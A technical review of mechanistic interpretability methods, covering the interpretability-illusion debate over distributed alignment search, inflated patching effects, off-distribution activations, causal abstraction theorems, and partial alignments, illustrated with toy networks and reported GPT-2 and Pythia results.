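*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how a single direction can mislead. A swap along a direction changes the output only if the base and source activations differ along it and later layers respond to it. These two properties can come from different parts of the direction. One part can be disconnected, meaning it varies with the concept but later layers don't respond to it. Another part can be dormant, meaning later layers respond to it but it has the same value on every input.

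In the toy network, h2 is disconnected and h3 is dormant. (Makelov and colleagues use the same network, with the coordinates in a different order.) Suppose an experimenter swaps along d = (0, 1, 1)/√2, with c = −1 in the base and c = +1 in the source:

1. The activations differ by Δ = (1, 1, 0) − (−1, −1, 0) = (2, 2, 0).
2. Along d, they differ by d·Δ = 2/√2 = √2, which comes entirely from h2.
3. The swap adds √2·d = (0, 1, 1) to the base, giving (−1, 0, 1).
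4. The output becomes −1 + 2·1 = 1, so z has risen by 2.

The output changes by the total effect, although swapping h2 or h3 alone doesn't change it. The swap turns half of the difference in h2 into a change in h3, which the network multiplies by 2. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that the swapped direction carries c.

The same result can also be described in rotated axes. Let p = (h2 + h3)/√2 and q = (h2 − h3)/√2. The output is then z = h1 + √2·p − √2·q, which equals c + c − c on every real input. Both p and q carry the concept, but their contributions to the output cancel, and the swap breaks this cancellation by changing only p. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in such a small linear network there is no reason to prefer either description. They argue that a similar change of axes in a transformer would have to mix the activations of different components,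 and they find it implausible that so many components contain pairs of signals that cancel.

### Name order and facts in GPT-2

They looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, using the name task that is now part of MIB, in which the model must complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. According to an earlier study, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The feedforward block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but the study found no significant contribution from it.

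Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in the hidden neurons of this block and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, trying to make the model choose the repeated name. They measured, in log odds, what percentage of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

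The paper's main check splits a direction into a part that later computation reads and a part that it ignores. The block multiplies its 3,072 hidden activations by a matrix that returns 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions cannot affect its output. In the residual stream, the later heads together read every direction, so the check counted only the dimensions used by the three heads that mainly copy the name, 192 in total, as read.

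| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden activation of the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its read part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its unread part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its read part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its unread part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

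Swapping everything in the feedforward block makes the model slightly more confident in the right name, yet swapping along just one direction inside the block removes almost half of its preference for that name. Most of this effect disappears without the unread part of the direction. The unread part also distinguishes the two name orders much better than the read part does, as expected if this is the illusion. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random matrices, so such a direction can exist even if the block has learned nothing about names.

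The direction in the residual stream is their success case. It keeps most of its effect without the unread part, and the heads that produce the signal write to it. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most strongly shifts the copying heads' attention from one name to the other is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. They consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to the illusion because everything that earlier layers contribute at the last token passes through it, so no signal can bypass the swap.

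The same pattern appeared for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Swapping activations along a trained direction in a feedforward block could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when the swap used only the part of the direction that affects the block's output, and swapping the block's whole hidden activation had a negligible effect.

This may also explain why ROME, a method that edits a fact by adding the product of two vectors to a block's output matrix, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that in many middle layers, ROME's edit is approximately equivalent to changing the activation along one direction. They scored each edit by dividing the rise in the new answer's probability by the largest possible rise. When they removed the unread part of the direction, every score fell below 0.001. A successful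 edit is therefore weak evidence that the layer stored the fact.

For any swap inside a feedforward block, one suggested check is to compare the effect of swapping along the full direction with the effect of swapping along only the part that affects the block's output. Another is to measure how much real activations vary along each part of the direction. It is also useful to compare both effects with that of swapping the whole component.

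### The case against calling it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion".

They first argue that the main check rejects correct directions. In the toy network, the correct direction is h1, or (1, 0, 0). The output depends on the activation only through the weights (1, 0, 2), so the read part of h1 is its projection onto that line, (0.2, 0, 0.4). Using this shorter vector in the swap formula changes z by 0.4 instead of 2. A check that treats this smaller change as a sign of illusion would reject the coordinate that carries c.

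However, the loss depends on the length of the vector. A swap along a line uses a vector of length 1, and when the read part is scaled to that length, z changes by the full 2. (Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that scaling makes the loss larger, but in this example it removes the loss.) Their criticism still applies, because the illusory direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 also passes the scaled check here, since its read part lies on the same line. A network with a single output number has only one readable direction, so the check can't tell an illusory direction from a genuine one. The check is better suited to a feedforward block with 768 readable dimensions.

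Their second, more general argument is that activations vary in whatever directions the inputs and earlier layers produce, which can include directions that later layers ignore. An accurate description of a distributed representation will therefore usually include a part that later layers ignore, and so will many swaps of single neurons. Wu and colleagues agree that the pattern is common, but call it "a simple fact about the geometry of representations". They think several descriptions of the toy network are valid at once, since c + c − c is a legitimate way to compute c.

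They also find the experimental evidence weak. In the name task, the trained directions in feedforward blocks changed at most 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the examples. Their own work with DAS had reached about 85% even in difficult transfer tests, so they take 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues defend the log-odds measure by arguing that several components often share a signal. Three components that each removed half of the preference would together reliably change the answer, even if none could do so alone. The accuracy objection is also weaker for the experiments on facts, where trained directions did change the answers.

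If better evidence appeared, Wu and colleagues would treat it as a discovery about latent causal structure. That is reasonable when studying what a network can be made to do. The most relevant number for whether GPT-2 passes the order of the names through this block on ordinary sentences is the −8% from swapping the whole block. It suggests that GPT-2 doesn't, whatever one calls the trained direction's effect.

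### How a part can exceed the whole

The trained direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect (140.7%) than the whole residual stream (123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz ask whether such an excess comes from the network or from the method. They call the effect of a learned direction inflated if it exceeds the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. Their paper is a recent preprint. They checked its first-order mathematics with the proof assistant Lean, but the measurements are provisional until other groups repeat them.

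The explanation starts from a linear approximation. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output z, taken halfway between them. Adding a small vector v to the base changes z by about w·v. If Δ is split into perpendicular parts v1, v2 and so on, then

w·Δ = w·v1 + w·v2 + …

To first order, the effects of patching each part of the state separately add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

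For a single direction d of length 1, the swapped part is (d·Δ)d, and its effect is (w·d)(d·Δ). Tanyel and Ayvaz collect these effects in a matrix,

M = average over pairs of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ),

so that the average effect of swapping along d is dᵀMd. Each diagonal entry is the effect of swapping one coordinate. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, is the effect of whole-state patching. It stays the same whichever perpendicular axes one chooses. The largest eigenvalue, λ1, is the largest effect that any single direction can have. For one pair of inputs, it is

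λ1 = ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|).

In the toy network, w = (1, 0, 2) and Δ = (2, 2, 0), so the rows of M are (2, 1, 2), (1, 0, 2) and (2, 2, 0). The diagonal entries are 2, 0 and 0, which match the effects of swapping h1, h2 and h3 earlier and add up to the total effect of 2. The largest eigenvalue is ½(2 + √5·√8) ≈ 4.16. These values are exact because the network is linear.

| Swapped direction | Change in z | Change from swapping everything else |
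|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean difference, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 2 | 0 |
| Output weights, (1, 0, 2)/√5 | 2 | 0 |
| Illusory direction, (0, 1, 1)/√2 | 2 | 0 |
| Direction with the largest effect, (0.71, 0.44, 0.55) | 4.16 | −2.16 |

Principal relevant component analysis picked the direction in the last row for this network, for much the same reason. It lies halfway between Δ, the direction along which the activation changes on real inputs, and w, the direction to which the output responds most strongly. The swap produces the activation (0.63, 0, 1.26). Most of the effect comes from h3, which never changes on real inputs, and swapping the rest of the activation as well would undo the change in h3.

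How much a part can exceed the whole depends on the angle θ between w and Δ. For a single pair of inputs with a positive total effect,

λ1 / whole-state effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ).

At 0° the ratio is 1, so no direction can have a larger effect than the whole state. In the toy network θ is 71.6° and the ratio is 2.08. As θ approaches 90°, the ratio grows without limit, because the effect of the whole state shrinks to zero while λ1 doesn't. The illusion described by Makelov and colleagues is related, but it is defined by how it produces an effect, which doesn't have to be unusually large.

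### What the training objective chooses

The network and the inputs determine the range of possible effects, and the training objective determines where in that range a learned direction ends up. DAS usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable, so training favours the direction with the largest possible effect. A squared error that targets the total effect is lowest when the swap produces exactly that effect, so training doesn't favour a larger one. The mean difference and ordinary probes don't use the effect of the swap.

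Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the residual stream at the last token after the final layer, where whole-state patching gives exactly the total effect. In 1,124 of the 1,168 combinations of task and model they kept, some direction clearly exceeded the total effect. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded it in 1,096 of these, and its median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect across models. When they started from the same directions but used squared error, the median difference from the total effect was only 3.0%.

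For tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the readout direction and the average change in the activation was 79.7°. At that angle, the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz could compute the angle before training any direction, and used it to predict the maximum effect with a median error between 2.1% and 5.6%, depending on the model. They excluded Gemma-2-9B from this test because it compresses its largest logits, which makes the linear approximation less accurate.

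The excess could arise because the whole state contains a second feature that works against the concept. In CausalGym's number-agreement tasks, for example, the noun changes along with its number, as from "minister" to "senators". Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt these pairs so that only the number changed. The excess remained in all 84 combinations of task and model, at about the same size, and changing only the noun had no effect on average.

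In a version of the name task with 20 different names, no single direction reached the total effect, though subspaces with 16 or more dimensions exceeded it. In three model families, the ratio of the learned effect to the total effect grew by 16 to 29% from the smallest to the largest of three sizes, so the problem doesn't seem to disappear in larger models.

### Inflated effects inside the network

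At earlier layers, a single token position usually carries only part of the total effect, so the reference, the effect of patching the whole state, has to be measured at each place. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 places in six models with up to 1 billion parameters. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of those places.

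Using the total effect as the target for the squared error did not solve the problem there, because the target was still larger than what most places contribute. The learned effect exceeded that of whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 times the total effect, close to the 0.11 for cross-entropy. When the target was instead the whole-state effect of each place, the learned effect stayed near it. Training a direction on the output therefore doesn't have to inflate its effect if the loss has a suitable target.

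A place might seem unimportant only because it works together with another, so Tanyel and Ayvaz also measured how much each place added when swapped together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer. Their stricter reference, G\*, is the larger of this added effect and the place's effect alone. At 4,300 places, G\* was not significantly above zero, yet swapping the DAS subspace still changed the output. The median change was 4% of the total effect, but one in ten was above 43%.

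Much of the excess comes from attention. How much information the last token takes from an earlier position depends partly on the activation there. If the difference between the base and source activations doesn't affect an attention head's score for that position, swapping the whole state leaves the head's attention unchanged. But a trained direction can combine that difference with a component that does affect the score, so swapping along that direction can increase attention to the position. This is the same construction as the illusion, with an attention score in place of the output.

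To measure this route, they froze all later attention weights at their base-run values. Freezing removed 58% of the excess over whole-state patching, summed over all places, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect. At the 4,300 places where G\* showed nothing, freezing removed 75% of the learned effect.

### A second look at CausalGym

These results change how to interpret CausalGym's ranking, which DAS led. DAS's published scores are a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times those of whole-state patching, depending on model size. The benchmark's released code also swaps the token positions of the base and source, which affects 19 of its 29 tasks. Tanyel and Ayvaz say they have informed the benchmark's authors.

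On the ten tasks unaffected by a programming error, DAS exceeded whole-state patching in all 90 published results, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. After Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the code and reran the other 19 tasks, the mean difference and linear probes rose to nearly the level of whole-state patching. DAS remained above it on every task at all five model sizes they reran. The error therefore explains part of the simpler methods' apparent weakness, and DAS's remaining lead comes from having a larger effect than patching the whole state at the same places.

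CausalGym also reports selectivity, measured with control tasks like those used for probes. DAS was no more selective than whole-state patching on the median task at seven of the nine model sizes. But when Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the map for one model, their results supported the route that CausalGym had inferred for words such as "ever", which need a word like "no" earlier in the sentence.

Counting correct answers can fail to show that swapping a subspace changes the output too much. If patching the whole state already gives the predicted answer on every pair, swapping a single direction gets the same score even if its effect is three times that of the whole-state patch.

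### A reporting check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for any learned effect e:

1. Measure G\* at the same place, with a confidence interval.
2. Report e/G\*. If the interval for this ratio is above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If G\* is not clearly above zero but e is, don't take e as evidence that the network uses the place.

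They also recommend repeating the measurement with frozen attention. All this takes at most five patched runs per test pair, and it works for directions found by any method. The table shows their examples from Qwen2.5-0.5B, where they used DAS to try to change the sentiment of a short text. It gives effects as multiples of the total effect.

| Place | e | G\* | e/G\* | Share of e removed by freezing attention |
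|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Last token, final layer | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | – | 88% |
| "very", layer 12, in another text | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 12% |

Judged by e alone, "cherished" at layer 10 would seem more important than "sweet" at layer 8. The whole-state effects give the opposite order.

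The check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is the right one. In the toy network, the illusory direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 has a ratio of exactly 1 and passes. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated has a ratio of 1.14 to whole-state patching, although several other tests support it. The check also misses effects that depend on three or more parts of a sentence together. It works best alongside evidence about which components write to a direction and which read from it.

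### Activations outside the normal range

Both problems involve activations that no input produces. Grant and colleagues found that three interventions shifted activations away from natural ones: adding a mean difference and reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, both in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and swapping activations with Boundless DAS in a model with 7 billion parameters. They measured the shifts with the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other. For each intervention, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

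It is hard to swap parts of activations without sometimes creating activations that the network doesn't normally produce. Grant and colleagues prove that if the normal activations fill a convex region, swapping individual coordinates between them will eventually produce a point outside it, unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

A swapped activation's distance from real activations doesn't show on its own whether the swap is misleading. In the toy network, swapping h1 gives (1, −1, 0), which is 2 away from the nearest real activation, but this is harmless because h2 doesn't affect the output. The illusory swap gives (−1, 0, 1), which is only 1.41 away, but it is misleading because it activates h3.

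A shift can also be harmless in a coordinate that later layers do use. Suppose they use only its sign, and its value is normally 1 for small objects and 3 for large ones. Giving a large object the value 1 creates a combination that never normally occurs, but the output stays the same. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a shift is harmless depends on the claim. A shift that cancels out before the output can still invalidate a claim about an intermediate step.

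They also constructed a network in which adding a mean difference gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. One of its hidden units computes h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 and replaces negative results with zero. The activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is zero for all four. Adding the mean difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit to 0.5. That increase alone makes the network answer "A", even though no real class A example activates the unit. If the altered activation is moved to the nearest mixture of real class A activations, the unit returns to zero and the network no longer answers "A".

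Such a change can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same unit and a number supplied by the context both contribute to a third class, C. The altered network gives the expected answer, "A", when this number is low, but answers "C" when it is 0.9. No real activation would produce "C" at that value. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far an intervention shifts the activations and testing it in varied contexts, although nobody can test every context.

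One way to reduce the shift is to add a second loss when training DAS. This loss compares the swapped activation with the average of real activations that have the variable values the swap should produce. It penalises the squared distance between the two and rewards high cosine similarity. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this loss brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

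On an artificial task with ten classes, training with the extra loss alone reduced the earth mover's distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, with IIA above 0.99 in both cases. In another version of the task, Grant and colleagues trained 30 alignments on some classes and tested them on others. Alignments that caused larger shifts in training transferred less well, and the size of the shift explained 73% of the variance in accuracy. These results are encouraging, but the data were very simple. Grant and colleagues also stress that smaller shifts make hidden routes less likely but don't rule them out, and that they have no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones.

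In the toy network, the target for a swap to c = +1 would be (1, 1, 0). Only a swap along the mean difference reaches it exactly, so the extra loss would rule out both the illusory direction and the direction with an effect of 4.16. But the loss would also be lower for the mean difference than for h1, even though half of the mean difference is the unread copy.

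## What a match between a network and an algorithm proves

Researchers who train a subspace with distributed alignment search (DAS) usually want to conclude that the network carries out the algorithm that supplied the predicted answers, not just that the subspace affects the output. Their evidence is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. Whether a high IIA justifies that conclusion depends on what kinds of mapping are allowed between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables.

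### Causal abstraction

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models. A causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule that computes it from earlier variables. The simplest intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value.

To compare the two models, one needs a map from network states to algorithm states, and a second map from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the second map covers,

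translation of (the network's state after i) = the algorithm's state after (the translation of i).

It then makes no difference whether one intervenes on the network and translates the result, or translates the intervention and runs the algorithm.

In the strictest version, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons. This rarely works in trained networks, because each neuron usually takes part in several variables. Researchers therefore apply an invertible map to each layer's activation, then assign each variable its own group of the new coordinates. In DAS this map is a rotation. Sutter and colleagues call the invertible map the alignment map, and point out that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be linear.

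### A match made by the map

Geiger and colleagues use two small circuits to show why the choice of maps matters. Both circuits take four bits, A1 to A4, and output 1 if A1 = A2 and A3 = A4, or if neither equality holds. The first circuit is the algorithm. It sets B1 to 1 if A1 = A2, sets B2 to 1 if A3 = A4, and outputs 1 if B1 = B2. The second circuit also stores whether A1 = A2 in D1, but it never uses D1. It computes D2 directly from all four bits and outputs it.

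When the base is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the source is (1, 0, 0, 0), the base gives B1 = 1, B2 = 1 and the answer 1 in the first circuit. Taking B1 from the source changes both B1 and the answer to 0. In the second circuit, taking D1 from the source changes nothing, so D1 does not match B1.

Suppose the map may recode the second circuit's variables. It keeps D1 and replaces D2 with E, which is 1 if D1 = D2 and 0 otherwise. On every input, E equals B2. The recoding is invertible, because D2 is 1 exactly when D1 = E. The base has (D1, E) = (1, 1), and taking D1 from the source gives (0, 1). Converting back gives D2 = 0, so the circuit answers 0, as the algorithm predicts. All other swaps work too, so the second circuit now matches the algorithm perfectly. But the conversion back compares D1 with E, which the circuit never does.

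This match is impossible if only linear maps are allowed. With values coded as +1 and −1, E is the product D1·D2, and no invertible linear map makes every swap succeed. Suppose one source differs from the base only in whether the first pair matches, and another differs only in whether the second pair matches. D2 changes by the same amount in both cases, but taking B1 from the source should change the answer only in the first case. Only D1 distinguishes the two cases, and a linear swap that used it would push the answer in the right direction for half of the bases and in the wrong direction for the others.

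### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that with unrestricted invertible maps, such a match is always available. Any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, tested with swaps between inputs, under five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Transformers with random weights satisfy this with probability 1, if their numbers have unlimited precision.
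- At every layer and for every possible answer, some activation makes the remaining layers give that answer.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Suppose there are only four inputs, and a layer has two coordinates, one for a variable of the algorithm and one spare. The map sends the four activations to (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Each coordinate alone then identifies the input, so the first one determines the value of the variable, whatever the variable is.

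Swapping the first coordinate from input 3 into input 1 gives the code (3, 1). No input has this code, so the map may convert it back to any unused activation. The code also determines the algorithm's prediction when the variable comes from input 3 and the rest comes from input 1. The map therefore converts (3, 1) to an activation that makes the later layers give that prediction.

There are always enough unused activations. A network's output changes continuously, so if one activation produces an answer by a clear margin, so do the uncountably many activations close enough to it. Swaps between countably many inputs create only countably many codes, so the map can assign each code its own activation and stay invertible.

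The map in this proof is in effect a table of the algorithm's predictions. It requires only that the network keep different inputs distinct and that some activation lead to each answer. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting.

### Can such maps be learned?

A map can exist even if no training procedure can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared rotations with maps computed by a reversible network, a non-linear network whose steps can all be undone exactly.

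The first test used the equality task from the paper that introduced DAS and a trained network with three layers of 16 neurons. When the map was a rotation, IIA for the variables that record whether two objects match fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests these variables become harder to find in later layers. When the map was a reversible network of ten layers, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers of the trained network, so this pattern depends on the type of map. The most complex maps also reached more than 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

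They then turned to the name task from the previous section, with the order of the names as the variable. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only those with 160 million or more learn the task. With a non-linear map, randomly initialised models of every size reached an IIA of 100%.

The theorem does not cover this result, because a random model doesn't solve the task, but the proof's construction suggests an explanation. A swap between two different sentences usually produces a new code, even if the names appear in the same order in both. The map can then send that code to the right answer, although the model alone would have given a wrong one.

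The map needed for a high IIA became simpler during training. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and a rotation came close only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's own accuracy. A high score for a simple map therefore seems to reveal something about the network that a high score for a complex map does not. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for linear encoding, but they cannot justify that view formally. They also note that the rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the rotation may have learned part of the task itself.

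One algorithm for the equality task stores the identity of the first object, and its IIA stayed near 0.5 with every map. The trained network had not lost this information, since no two of 1,280,000 inputs produced the same activation. But in the third layer, the closest activations were only about 0.0003 apart, while activations that differed in whether a pair matched were at least about 0.015 apart. When trained on 1,000 examples, the reversible network reached an IIA above 0.99 for this algorithm on those examples. When trained on 1,280,000, it did not exceed 0.55 even on the training data, so it probably lacked the capacity for such a complicated map.

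### Accepting the theorem and asking for explanation

Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to an old problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, under a loose enough definition, physical systems carry out computations that nobody would attribute to them. One response is to require that the system's causes and effects mirror those of the computation. The theorem shows that this requirement is not enough if the map between the two is unrestricted.

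They accept this consequence. Even a contrived map gives real control over the network, because an experimenter can use it to produce each output the algorithm predicts. So they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but deny that every true claim of this kind explains much.

The choice of maps also affects what counts as a representation. In the account they use, part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. With simple maps, the representation is a group of neurons or a region of activation space. If looser maps are allowed, even the second circuit represents whether the first pair matches, but the representation is a complicated operation on the circuit. A contrived match can therefore meet all three conditions if the map is loose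 enough.

Geiger and colleagues also require a useful match to support predictions about the network. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child has learned the general algorithm, they should be able to do the same task with arrows easily. A match is more likely to support predictions like this if the map is based on quantities that the network itself uses.

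They also write that Sutter and colleagues found such maps very hard to learn in practice. That is true of the algorithm that stores the first object, but for the other algorithms the learned maps were often nearly perfect.

### Asking for generalisation

The theorem's map is perfect on all inputs, including new ones. A test on new inputs therefore cannot rule that map out, but it can show whether a map trained on a sample works beyond that sample.

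How much such a test reveals depends on how different its inputs are from the training inputs. In the name task, the maps for random models scored 100% on test sentences not used in training, but the learned map failed when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. Wu and colleagues similarly found that subspaces DAS had learned from an untrained model failed every transfer test. Failure on new inputs doesn't prove that the network lacks the algorithm, because another map might have generalised.

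### Allowing only linear maps

The proof doesn't work if the map must be linear. It needs a map that can send each mixed code to any chosen activation, whereas a linear map is determined by where it sends one set of basis vectors. But requiring linearity doesn't prevent the misleading swaps described in the previous section, which all used linear subspaces.

The restriction to linear maps also needs its own justification. One justification is that layers can extract linearly encoded information in a single step. But researchers who use only linear maps cannot conclude from their successes that networks encode everything linearly, because they have not looked for nonlinear encodings.

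Geiger and colleagues describe evidence of non-linear encoding in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. These networks store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the sequence in the vector's magnitude. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. The circles for the days of the week each lie in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so they are not a counterexample.

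If researchers found such a variable in a language model, a low IIA from a linear search would no longer be good evidence that a variable is absent. Suppose a network stores a concept as the product of two coordinates, h1 and h2, each +1 or −1, and later layers compute that product. Swapping values along any single direction fails to transfer the concept correctly for some pairs of inputs. Swapping both coordinates works, but it also copies any other information in h1. Recoding (h1, h2) as (h1, h1·h2) gives the concept its own coordinate, and swapping that coordinate always works.

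This recoding also made the second circuit appear to match the algorithm. The later layers of the product network perform the computation that the recoding reveals, but the circuit lacks that computation and the recoding supplies it. The map has the same formula in both cases, so only examining the later layers can distinguish them. Sutter and colleagues call the general problem the non-linear representation dilemma, because once non-linear maps are allowed, there is no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. They compare it to the unresolved debate about how complex a probe should be, and recommend deciding case by case.

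### Matching the claim to the evidence

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that many disputes in interpretability arise because researchers make claims that need stronger evidence than they have. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

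| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Editing here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the edit works on new kinds of attack |
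| Counterfactual | For a prompt the model wrongly answered, which edit would have made it refuse? | This edit would have caused refusal in this run | The same edit works on other prompts |

According to Joshi and colleagues, researchers often describe evidence from the first two rungs in the language of the third. For example, a written description of a sparse autoencoder feature may predict when the feature is active, which is an association, and researchers then conclude that the feature stands for the concept described. Similarly, deleting a group of components may change a model's behaviour on the tested prompts, but this doesn't show that no other group would have the same effect.

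They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for claims about a specified edit, because an experimenter can make the edit and rerun the network on the same prompt. Their view is more convincing for claims about concepts, such as what the model would have answered if it had represented the request as harmful, because testing such a claim requires already knowing which edit corresponds to the concept.

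Evidence of the right kind can still fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that can't be distinguished using the evidence. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence determines which class it belongs to. In these terms, Sutter's theorem means that if any map between the network and the algorithm is allowed, every algorithm for the task is in the same class, even when scores on swaps are perfect.

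Some methods provably recover features almost uniquely. Sparse shift autoencoders, for example, learn from pairs of inputs that differ in an unknown set of concepts. Under certain assumptions, they recover the features that vary, up to their order and scale. They cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data.

Even perfect recovery of a feature would not show that the network computes with it. In the toy network, a method could be guaranteed to find h2 and measure it exactly, even though the output does not depend on h2. Showing that a network uses a feature requires an intervention.

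### Stating a partial match

Most alignments are neither perfect nor useless, and an IIA of 0.78 does not show where the match fails. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, sort the inputs by whether an alignment holds for them. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network gets right, so that its mistakes on the task don't count against the alignment.
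2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with DAS.
3. Connect two inputs if swaps between them give the predicted answer in both directions. Then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

They tested it on GPT-2 Small, which they had trained to compute "(o1 and o2) or o3", where each of the three conditions was true half the time. At one position in layer 7, DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. When they sorted the inputs, they found that the alignment held among those where "o1 and o2" was false. For those inputs the answer is o3, so a subspace that holds only o3 appears to hold the answer.

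A calculation supports this diagnosis. Suppose the subspace holds only o3, and the pairs are random. If o3 is true in the source, which happens half the time, both the network and the algorithm answer "true". Otherwise, the network's answer depends on "o1 and o2" in the base, while the algorithm's depends on "o1 and o2" in the source. These agree in 10 of 16 cases, so the expected IIA is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.81, close to the reported value.

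The alignment also held among the remaining inputs, where "o1 and o2" was true, but failed for swaps between the two groups. High IIA in this second group is weak evidence, because the answer there is always "true" and a swap that does nothing would also score 100%. High IIA in the first group is more informative, although a group chosen because swaps succeed in it will always score high. The classifier is a better test. It could predict the group of new inputs from either the truth values of the conditions or features from a sparse autoencoder.

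Li and colleagues then added "o1 and o2" to the algorithm as a separate variable. DAS found a nearly perfect alignment for it at another position and a weaker one at an earlier layer. Sorting the inputs for the weaker alignment showed that o1 was the next missing variable. A partial match can therefore be stated as a conditional claim, such as "when o1 and o2 are not both true, this subspace determines the answer", and the condition can suggest how to improve the algorithm.

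### The toy network

One possible algorithm stores the toy network's concept c in a variable v and answers "are" if v = +1 and "is" if v = −1. The base has c = −1 and the source has c = +1, so replacing the base's v with the source's should raise the output z = h1 + 2·h3 above 0.

| Coordinates after the map | Coordinate swapped as v | New activation | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2, h3 | h1 | (1, −1, 0) | 1 |
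| h1, h2, h3 | h2 | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 |
| h1 − h2, h2, h3 | h2 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| h1, h2, h3 − ½·h2 | h2 | (−1, 1, 1) | 1 |

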